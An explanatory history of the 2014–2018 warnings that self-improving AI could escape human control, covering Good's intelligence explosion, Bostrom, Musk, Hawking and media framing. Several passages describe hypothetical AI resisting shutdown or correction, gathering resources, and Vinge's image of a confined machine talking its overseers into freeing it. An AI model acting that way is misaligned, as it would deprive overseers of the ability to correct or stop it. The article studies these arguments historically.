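# Warnings that self-improving machines would overcome humanity: the alarm of 2014 to 2018, why public attention moved to other threats, and how the alarm returned

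## What did the warnings claim a machine could do?

Between 2014 and 2018, several famous scientists and technology executives warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. The best known were the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates. Newspapers often turned these warnings into stories about robots rising up. Public attention then moved to more immediate harms, such as biased algorithms, disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, until the alarm returned in 2023 and, more strongly, in September 2026.

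The warnings were about a superintelligence, a machine much better than the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. People who fear such a machine call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Their reasoning doesn't depend on robots or on machines hating humans. The British mathematician I. J. Good had set out most of it by 1965.

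### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park and shared his interest in thinking machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and one with a baby Newton's for a little more money. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was put together, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected science to advance explosively from that point, which he guessed would come in 1978.

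Three years later, Good (1965) condensed this into a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine is a better designer than the people who designed it and can produce a machine better than itself. The new machine is a better designer again, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

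The argument depends heavily on the "and so on", which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left implicit. One AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building AI systems. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, or self-improvement for short. The term means that an AI system does the work that makes the next one more capable, so that each gain helps produce the next. The name is slightly misleading, since no machine has to rewrite itself. Building a successor counts, and in Ord's usage it counts even while humans still do most of the work.

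An intelligence explosion is the predicted result of accelerating self-improvement, in which machine ability far exceeds human ability within a short time. Good's premises do not guarantee this acceleration, because they do not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes.

### Does each round get easier or harder?

Ord retells an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985. In it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and computer speed doubles in the first two years. Because these systems run on the computers they improve, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, an infinite number of doublings would take four years in total.

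However, research usually gets harder as it goes on, because people find the easy ideas first. The table compares Solomonoff's case with two others. In the middle column, the growing difficulty exactly cancels the researchers' growing speed, and in the right-hand column, the difficulty more than cancels the speed.

| Ability compared with the start | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | Each doubling takes the same time | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last |
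|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 times | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 16 times | 3 years 9 months | 8 years | 30 years |
| 1,024 times | 4 years, less about a day and a half | 20 years | 2,046 years |

In all three columns every machine builds a better successor, just as Good supposed. Only the left-hand one is an explosion.

Economists have expressed the same contest as an equation. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write the speed of improvement as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of AI software and E is the research labour that goes into improving it. λ measures how much extra progress extra labour brings, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E rises in step with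 A and the growth rate of A varies as A^(λ−β). The outcome then depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of A comes sooner than the one before. If r is exactly 1, doublings come at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues average values from three branches of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in roughly 17 months, and what now takes a year then takes about five weeks. Progress accelerates more slowly here than in Solomonoff's calculation, and the inputs are uncertain. In two of the three branches, the plausible range for r extends well below 1 (to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other), which is the case shown in the right-hand column. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of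 computing power or data.

An explosion would not continue to infinity, although the four-year sum suggests it would. Ord shows that ability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the time each system takes to produce a better successor shrinks towards zero, and training a model and running experiments will always take some time. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up, settle at a steady but very fast rate, and finally level off. Good also allowed for a ceiling in 1962, when he conceded that machines might never match gifted humans, though he bet against it. The warnings could still be right if there is a ceiling, provided it is far above human ability and machines approach it quickly.

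### What turns speed into danger

Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1962 he had imagined medicine making giant strides every month, with a single machine under the control of the United Nations. However fast a machine improves, it doesn't threaten human survival if it does what people want and lets them fix it when it goes wrong, though it might put a great many of them out of work.

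Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is easy to leave out, and Ord's quotation from the passage ends one sentence before it. The danger is that the condition fails, which requires two things to be true of the machine besides its intelligence.

One claim was that a machine could pursue something other than what people want. It would not need feelings to do this, just as a missile can lock on to the wrong ship without any ill will toward the crew. Good answered the objection that a machine cannot have motives without pleasure or pain by saying that homing missiles behave as if they had motives.

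Engineers routinely repair faults such as a wrong goal, so the machine must also have the means to prevent the repair and a reason to use them. The usual explanation is that almost any goal gives it a reason, because it will not achieve that goal if people switch it off or give it a new one. A machine able to plan ahead could work that out. AI researchers later disagreed about whether real systems would behave this way.

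The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that neither confinement nor built-in rules would keep a machine under control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in their own houses, with only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and that human competition would favour the rival. This second argument seems stronger because it rests on how companies and armies behave, whereas the prisoner story assumes that the machine would want to escape, which is the point in dispute.

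People could also lose control without any resistance from the machine. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with his bombs. In the passage, people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until the systems that keep society running are too complicated for anyone to manage and switching them off "would amount to suicide". The passage had troubled Joy before he knew who wrote it. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous but still found some merit in the reasoning.

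All these routes end in loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter to them. Self-improvement makes this more likely in two ways. First, it leaves people less time to notice a fault. Second, Chan and colleagues argue that if AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, people lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find what has gone wrong, and a system with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of later systems.

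### The older story of revolt

Long before Good, the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1920) told a different story about machines and their makers in his play *R.U.R.* The play introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are artificial people, grown in a factory and sold around the world as tireless workers. A visitor, Helena Glory, pities them and persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more human. The robots then rise against their masters and kill everyone but one builder. Čapek wrote the play three years after the Russian Revolution, and it is as much about workers as about machines.

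The villain of the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, is Skynet, a military computer network. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet learns at an accelerating rate, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. People tend to forget that this plot is fairly close to the argument above, in which a machine improves quickly and then resists correction. But the films spend most of their running time on armed, human-shaped machines that hunt people down, and it is hard to watch those without seeing malice.

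In the revolt story, the machine has to become like us before it becomes dangerous. It must wake up, feel wronged and want revenge, and it needs a body to fight with. Good's machine needs none of this, and Vinge's prisoner gets out by giving advice. The argument that computers cannot resent anything is therefore a good reply to Čapek, but it does not answer Good. To answer Good, one has to argue that machines will not get much better at designing machines, that people will manage to give them the right goals, or that people will always be able to step in.

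### The warnings before 2014

Decades before Hawking and Musk gave their warnings, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. At a symposium co-sponsored by NASA in March 1993, Vinge argued that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era" would end soon afterwards. He called this event the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good's two dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine, but Vinge's range has not yet ended.

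Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, described a related fear in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, though his argument differed somewhat from Good's. Joy grouped robots with engineered organisms and microscopic machines, and he feared them all because they could copy themselves. One robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. A machine that copies itself need not be clever or able to design anything better than itself. By October the fear was already being linked to films. A New Jersey newspaper ran Dixon (2000), *Our Technological Future*, under a headline that went on to give *Star Trek* and *Terminator* as the alternatives.

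In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel wanted to reassure the public that such outcomes were unlikely, and it traced some of the fear to popular novels and films. Some members still asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and find out how likely one was. Not all members were sceptical. David McAllester told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that a machine would definitely bootstrap itself to greater ability eventually, possibly within a couple of decades.

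The New York Times covered the panel in a front-page story, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), on a Sunday in July 2009, a month before the panel's report came out. With it, the newspaper printed a photograph of a robot that could plug itself in to recharge, captioned "Servant now, master later?" Further down, the newspaper reported that the researchers "generally discounted" a centralised superintelligence and had worried more about criminals using AI, about jobs and about robots that kill on their own. Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story".

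Both halves of that article were accurate, and an editor chose which half went on top. Communication scholars call the angle from which a news story presents a subject its frame. The frame suggests what the problem is and who is to blame. Scholars use a second term, agenda-setting, for the effect that the amount of coverage has on how important people think a subject is.

In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The announcement, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, opened with Good's 1965 paper, which it wrongly placed in *New Scientist*, and quoted his phrase "last invention" without the proviso about control. The centre did not yet have premises or long-term funding, as *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study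 of Existential Risk* later explained. In 2014 Hawking and three fellow scientists, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, named it as one of four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the problem, and complained that almost nobody else was.

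## Who raised the alarm between 2014 and 2018, and what did they say?

Hawking's three co-authors were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and two physicists, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. A version of their article came out in April 2014, and The Independent ran it on 1 May, when *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer, was in cinemas. They wrote that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

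Most of their argument came from Good, whom they credited. They added that no law of physics stops particles from computing better than those in a human brain, so progress need not end at the human level. A machine beyond that level might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether it can be controlled at all. The closest they came to giving a date was a comparison with aliens who announce that they will arrive in a few decades, to which humanity replies that it will leave the lights on. The Atlantic remarked that few readers cared.

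The four wanted more research, and some of them had ties to the institutes they named. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted a few days later that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Tegmark also helped lead another of them, the Future of Life Institute. The newspaper's biographical notes listed their university posts and books but not these connections.

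### Bostrom's book

Several of the people who gave warnings over the next year had read *Superintelligence*, a book that Nick Bostrom published in the summer of 2014. Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had set out to write about existential risks of every kind, but the chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into a separate file. Khatchadourian (2015), in the New Yorker profile *The Doomsday Invention*, thought Bostrom contributed rigour more than originality. Many of the ideas came from the edges of academia, including a 1990s internet group whose members hoped technology would abolish death. The book was dense but became a New York Times best-seller.

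Bostrom extended the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being shut down. He thought even a machine built to win a game might gather resources and invent technology, because these also help with almost any goal. He called such steps "instrumental goals". While pursuing them, the machine might give people no more thought than people give ants.

One of Bostrom's examples was Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. After ten thousand practice matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small ships that could not move, most of them expendable, and beat its human opponents in a national tournament. Its opponents insisted on new rules, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. The example shows that a program can reach its goal in a way nobody expected, but Bostrom had only an argument to support the claim that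 a program would resist its operators.

He also thought that people might get little warning, even without an intelligence explosion. Researchers might struggle for decades to build a machine as intelligent as a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot. But a village idiot's brain is almost identical to a genius's, so the step from one to the other might be short, and nobody would feel alarmed until the machine was about to take it. Bostrom feared that learning to control such a machine would take longer than learning to build one, so he wanted work on control to start early.

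Bostrom was less certain than some of his admirers. He wrote that many of the points in the book were "probably wrong", and added in a note that he didn't know which ones. He took his dates from a poll of AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

Bostrom argued for acting even if the danger was unlikely, because extinction would also prevent every future life. He imagined that those lives could include trillions of digital minds spread across the cosmos. If that future has even a 1% chance, he calculated, then reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives today. But the same reasoning makes almost any imaginable danger urgent, so it can't be used to decide whether machines deserve more attention than asteroids.

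### Musk and Hawking in late 2014

Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He was not an AI researcher, but according to the Live Science article *Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'*, he, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had invested $40 million in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain. Musk had told CNBC in June that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology because it might be dangerous.

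On 24 October Musk took questions at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, and someone in the audience brought up AI. Musk said that if he had to guess humanity's biggest existential threat, it was "probably that". He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some regulatory oversight, maybe national and international. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, and he compared AI developers to the man in stories who trusts a pentagram and holy water to control the demon. He was so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

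Musk's line about the demon is livelier than the cautious opening of his answer, but it implies that the machine has a will and a good deal of malice, and Good and Bostrom needed neither for their arguments. Musk put the argument more exactly at a Vanity Fair conference around the same time, when he imagined a program that is told to get rid of spam and concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans.

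In November 2014 a comment by Musk appeared on Edge.org, a website where scientists and technologists discuss ideas, and disappeared within minutes. Business Insider preserved the text in *Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years*. Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most, and wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had no idea how fast the field was moving. TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years* that he had sent the remark by email and had not meant to publish it. Nobody else in the first wave predicted danger so soon. Superintelligence did not exist when the ten years ended in November 2024, but Musk had never explained what would count as "seriously dangerous".

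Hawking gave his best-known warning when the BBC asked him about the computer he used to speak. He had motor neurone disease, and Intel had built him a new system that learned his habits and suggested his next word. In the BBC's report of 2 December 2014, headed *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full artificial intelligence, if people developed it, "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, and that people, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

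He gave no date and proposed no remedy. In May he and his co-authors had written that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The few sentences the BBC quoted in December included neither that condition nor any account of what the machine would be trying to do, so they did not explain why a fast machine would lead to the end of humanity.

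The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and was more optimistic than Hawking. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge for "a decently long time" and that AI would be a force for good. Yet he expected full AI within the next few decades. Like Hawking, he accepted that a machine beyond human intelligence might conceivably destroy people, though he thought it might instead help or ignore them.

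### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre, helped pay for it. The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a talk without the speaker's permission. The programme, which the institute published in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had four themed sessions. Three covered the economy, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and law and ethics. The other, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", included talks by Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk. Vinge, who had predicted the Singularity in 1993, sat on its panel.

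The fourth speaker in that session was Bart Selman of Cornell, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. He told Khatchadourian that the attitude in 2009 had been "it's not going to happen". Deep learning had since made such confidence harder. This method uses networks of simple units to find patterns in large amounts of data, and since about 2010 it had broken records in recognising speech and images. Russell said that almost every colleague he talked to could name some progress they had not expected. Tegmark still considered the mixture of guests risky and joked about it, recalling someone's advice to put Valium in the drinks.

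The meeting led to an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which the institute announced on 11 January. The letter is short and mild. Its signers agreed that AI was making steady progress, that its potential benefits were huge, and that researchers should work on making it beneficial as well as more capable. Their most direct sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or regulation.

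More than 70 people signed the letter at first, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the number later passed 8,000. They included Hawking, Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but also three leading deep learning researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and all three founders of DeepMind. People could sign the letter without fearing a superintelligence. LeCun, for example, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had tried to talk Musk out of that fear over dinner two months earlier.

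Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) gave the details in a longer document attached to the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. They began with jobs, the law on self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They observed that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than receive thanks for saving 20,000 lives.

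They organized the technical research around questions an engineer would ask. For verification, the question is "Did I build the system right?" and for validity, it is "Did I build the right system?" Security means keeping attackers from tampering with the system. For control, the question is "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" They illustrate a failure of validity with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt. The robot is working properly, but its designers should have specified a clean floor as the goal.

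The later part of the document returns to these four problems as they apply to machines that outperform people at most mental tasks, and draws on Bostrom's book several times. It calls for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not try to avoid a shutdown. Self-improvement raises a further difficulty, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in logic, rules out the obvious way for a powerful formal system to establish that another system much like itself is reliable. A machine might therefore be unable to prove its successor safe before building it. The document leaves open whether anyone could get round this.

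"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discussed the intelligence explosion last, quoting both the AAAI panel's scepticism and its wish for more research. The paper compared spending on such research to buying home insurance, which makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is more than negligible. This argument is more modest than Bostrom's calculation about digital minds, and it does not depend on how many people might live in the future.

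### The $10 million

On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Robohub reprinted as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He added, "I agree with them", although the researchers had committed themselves to much less than he had.

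Most of the money was for technical research, with the rest for fields such as economics and law. The institute chose 37 projects. *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported that they included a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", and that a further $1.5 million was for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) named the recipients as Bostrom's institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy also contributed.

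Musk was an adviser to the Cambridge centre, and Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom's institute was helping to evaluate proposals for the programme. Few people worked on the subject in 2015, so some overlap between advisers, assessors and recipients was hard to avoid.

### Gates, Altman and Wozniak

Bill Gates expressed concern on 28 January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A user asked how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Gates didn't address encryption, but wrote, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." Quartz printed his answer in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. "A few decades after that" they would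 be intelligent enough to cause concern. He said he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned, although he put the danger decades later than Musk had in November.

A few days earlier, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, as The Week noted in *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans*. Horvitz had convened the 2009 panel, and he had just signed the open letter.

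Sam Altman made the argument at greater length. He had been a student in Stanford's AI laboratory and was now running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to cause a disaster, but also more likely to leave survivors. He wrote that a machine might wipe people out without being evil, because it had a use for the resources they live on, just as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria ill. Because of self-improvement, he found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred.

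In a second post, Altman asked governments to regulate AI development. He said they should watch for groups making unusual progress and have companies show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, governments could require developers to work on computers with no outside connection and have a human approve every round of self-improvement. Altman doubted that these measures would prevent more than accidents, but neither Hawking nor Musk had offered a plan as specific. Altman thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, in particular for reading the drafts. Altman and Musk helped start OpenAI later that year.

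Wozniak was the least consistent of those who raised the alarm. In March 2015 he told the Australian Financial Review, "Computers are going to take over from humans, no question." Kline quoted the remark in *3 Things Apple Inc's Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Wants You To Know*. Wozniak also wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants. Trusted Reviews reported in *Computers are going to take over* that he thought machines could surpass human intellect in as little as 30 years.

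In June, Wozniak told a conference in Austin, Texas, that he "got over" his fear and that machines would not be able to take over for "hundreds of years", according to *We're all going to be robots' pets one day* (Snyder, 2015). He reasoned that very intelligent machines would know they had to preserve nature, and that people are part of nature. This might explain why he was less afraid, but not why his estimate had moved by centuries in three months.

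### Musk against Zuckerberg

The dinner at which LeCun argued with Musk took place at Zuckerberg's house in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014. Metz (2018) revealed it three and a half years later in a New York Times article, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist and had invited him so that Facebook's researchers could change his mind, but they failed. LeCun remembered Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

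In January 2017 Musk sat on a panel at another private meeting of the Future of Life Institute, at Asilomar. The moderator asked each of the nine panellists whether superintelligence was possible. Eight said yes. Musk said "No", which got a laugh because the audience knew he thought it was. He later told them that the world was heading for "either superintelligence or civilization ending". He advised connecting human brains directly to machines, and a few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company that aimed to do so.

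Musk took the warning to politicians on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs. Musk replied that they would do everything better than people, but that he worried more about AI as "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to a transcript that the e-Discovery Team published as *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He thought people would not know how to react until they saw robots "going down the street killing people". That remark gave reporters an image of killer robots, which is not part of Good's argument.

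Musk argued that governments normally regulate an industry only after a lot of bad things have happened and the public has complained for years. He thought this was tolerable for cars, aircraft, food and drugs, because their failures harm some people but not society as a whole, while AI regulation that came so late would fail to prevent the harm. He also said that one company could not slow down alone, because a competitor would "crush" it and its shareholders would ask why it was falling behind. Vinge had made much the same point about rivalry in 1993. Musk concluded that regulators should make every company pause until the regulators were satisfied that it was safe to go on.

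This demand was much firmer than the one he had made at MIT. He gave the governors no date, but he told them that he had seen the most advanced AI and that they should be really concerned. They had no way to check what he had seen.

Zuckerberg answered later that month in a live video, calling Musk's views "pretty irresponsible". He argued that panic so early in the development of AI could deprive people of the benefits of self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed this with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited."

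Musk's reply did not deal with the objection. Zuckerberg was worried about the harm delay would do, and Musk about a mistake that nobody could undo. Both harms could be real, and which is greater depends heavily on how soon a dangerous machine might arrive. Neither man offered any evidence about that in this exchange. Musk used an argument like Zuckerberg's when it suited him. In 2018, after two fatal crashes in which Tesla's driving software had been in use, he scolded journalists on a call with investors for ignoring the deaths that such technology could prevent. His fear of superintelligence never stopped him from wanting more ordinary AI, and a few weeks after the dinner of 2014 he had telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of AI researchers he could hire.

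Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, considered both men's views extreme. He told Metz that the threat had not arrived, but that people should use the quiet years to prepare for "when things get serious in the decades to come". Hawking had died by then, and the first wave of warnings was nearly over.

### How far the speakers agreed

| Who and when | When the danger might come | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
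| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, spring 2014 | In the coming decades | More research |
| Musk, October and November 2014 | Five years, or ten at most | Some regulatory oversight |
| Hawking, December 2014 | No date | No proposal |
| Signers of the open letter, January 2015 | No date | More research |
| Gates, January 2015 | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | No proposal |
| Altman, 2015 | Perhaps ten years, perhaps a hundred | Regulation and research |
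| Wozniak, March 2015 | About 30 years | No proposal |
| Wozniak, June 2015 | Hundreds of years, and probably no danger | No proposal |
| Musk, July 2017 | No date | Regulators who can make companies pause |

The speakers' predicted dates ranged from five years to several centuries away. They all believed that a machine far more intelligent than people would be dangerous, though Wozniak had stopped believing this by June 2015.

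Of the people named in the table, only Russell had made a career in AI research. A philosopher or a physicist can examine whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist correction, but how soon anyone could build one depends on the state of AI research, on which Hawking and Gates had no special authority.

The speakers did not reach their views separately, either. Gates cited Musk, and Wozniak cited Musk and Hawking. Musk, Gates and Altman recommended Bostrom's book, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark relied on it when they wrote the document behind the open letter. Musk then gave that letter as the reason for his donation, part of which went to Bostrom's institute. Hawking, Musk, Russell and Tegmark advised the same centre in Cambridge.

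Newspaper readers early in 2015 could find half a dozen eminent people who agreed with the argument, but these people shared some of the same reasons, so their agreement added less support than independent judgments would have. That doesn't make the argument wrong. Russell's support added the most independent evidence, because he knew from his own work how AI systems go wrong when their designers specify the wrong goal.

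## How did the warnings become headlines about robots rising up?

In December 2014 the BBC quoted Hawking's warning that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race. The warning did not mention robots, and the only thing Hawking called robotic in the article was his own computer-generated voice. The BBC's headline kept close to his words, but halfway down the page the BBC added the subheading "Rise of the robots", just above Rollo Carpenter's remark that nobody was close to having the computing power for such a machine.

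Other outlets moved the robots up to the first sentence. The New Daily, an Australian news site, reported that Hawking had "warned robots could one day pose a threat to mankind". The London newspaper City AM opened with a "robot revolution". As evidence that robots were getting smarter, it cited a computer program with no body that had fooled judges into thinking it was a person. Both outlets quoted the same three sentences from the BBC interview, and City AM added Musk's line about summoning the demon, from more than a month earlier.

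The warnings probably became headlines about robots partly because self-improving software is hard to photograph. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives a typical headline of the period as "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". The picture was usually an evil-looking robot with a weapon. According to the institute, such articles combined three misconceptions: that the machine would have to be conscious, that it would have to be evil and that it would have to be a robot. A superintelligence would need only an internet connection, because it could pay or manipulate people to act for it. Scientific American published an interview with the institute's president as *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, with a picture of a robot arm.

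### A letter about research

The open letter of January 2015 only called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, so it offered reporters less material than Hawking had. The BBC covered it under the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. Nobody had pledged to limit research, and the signers wanted nearly the opposite, since the Future of Life Institute had recommended "expanded research".

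The technology site CNET ran the headline *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Statt's first sentence described a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". He said it was decades away, but also that experts were preparing for "when -- not if" machines become smarter than people. The letter took no position on whether they would.

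The Irish site Silicon Republic exaggerated further with the headline *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (Gorey, 2015), although there was no deal. Gorey wrote that the signers were promising that AI would not end humanity, but conceded that the institute was "not putting it in such dramatic terms". He also reported that the institute wanted more regulation, which the letter does not mention.

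Silicon Republic's headline named Hawking and Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Several leaders of deep learning had signed the same letter, but few readers would have recognised their names. Hawking and Musk were famous, and both had already said things more quotable than anything in the letter. The BBC's report included a clip of Hawking from December and ended with his lines about the end of the human race. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* used Musk's October remarks about an existential threat in the same way. Both outlets made clear that the quotations were older than the letter, but a reader could easily think they explained what it meant.

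People then began to mistake the stronger wording for the letter's own. A user called hypnosec posted *AI Experts Sign Open Letter Pledging To Protect Mankind From Machines* on Slashdot, a site where readers share technology news. The post said the signers wanted research that would be beneficial "while protecting mankind from machines". That phrase closely matches CNET's headline but does not appear in the letter.

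Film images also helped turn the warnings into stories about robots rising up. Gorey's article carried a picture of a Terminator, and IFLScience claimed in a picture caption that leading thinkers wanted to act now "to prevent the creation of terminators". Some outlets paired a restrained headline with a picture that suggested a story about robots. Griffin's (2015) *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, in The Independent, described the letter fairly, but its picture showed Hawking with the out-of-control machines from the film *I, Robot*. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was equally restrained, but its picture showed Roboy, a humanoid robot from the University of Zurich.

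The University of Washington's headline, *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), was more faithful to the letter and used its adjectives. But the university was publicising two of its professors and did not have to compete for readers with other sites running the same story.

### Sofge's attack

Erik Sofge criticised this coverage on 15 January in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He described how a reporter could produce such a story with almost no work by reading the letter online, interviewing nobody who wrote it, pasting in old quotations from Musk and Hawking, and adding a headline that makes people think of androids crushing skulls. He pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted any of the researchers behind the letter, and called the BBC's headline a "falsehood".

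Sofge also said of the reporters, "They are lying to you," and in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, which he posted on Slashdot as malachiorion (2015), he wrote that they were getting the story "wrong on purpose". He had good evidence that they were careless, but none that they meant to mislead. The institute published its letter on a Sunday, and Silicon Republic and The Independent published their articles on Monday, so haste could explain most of what he found.

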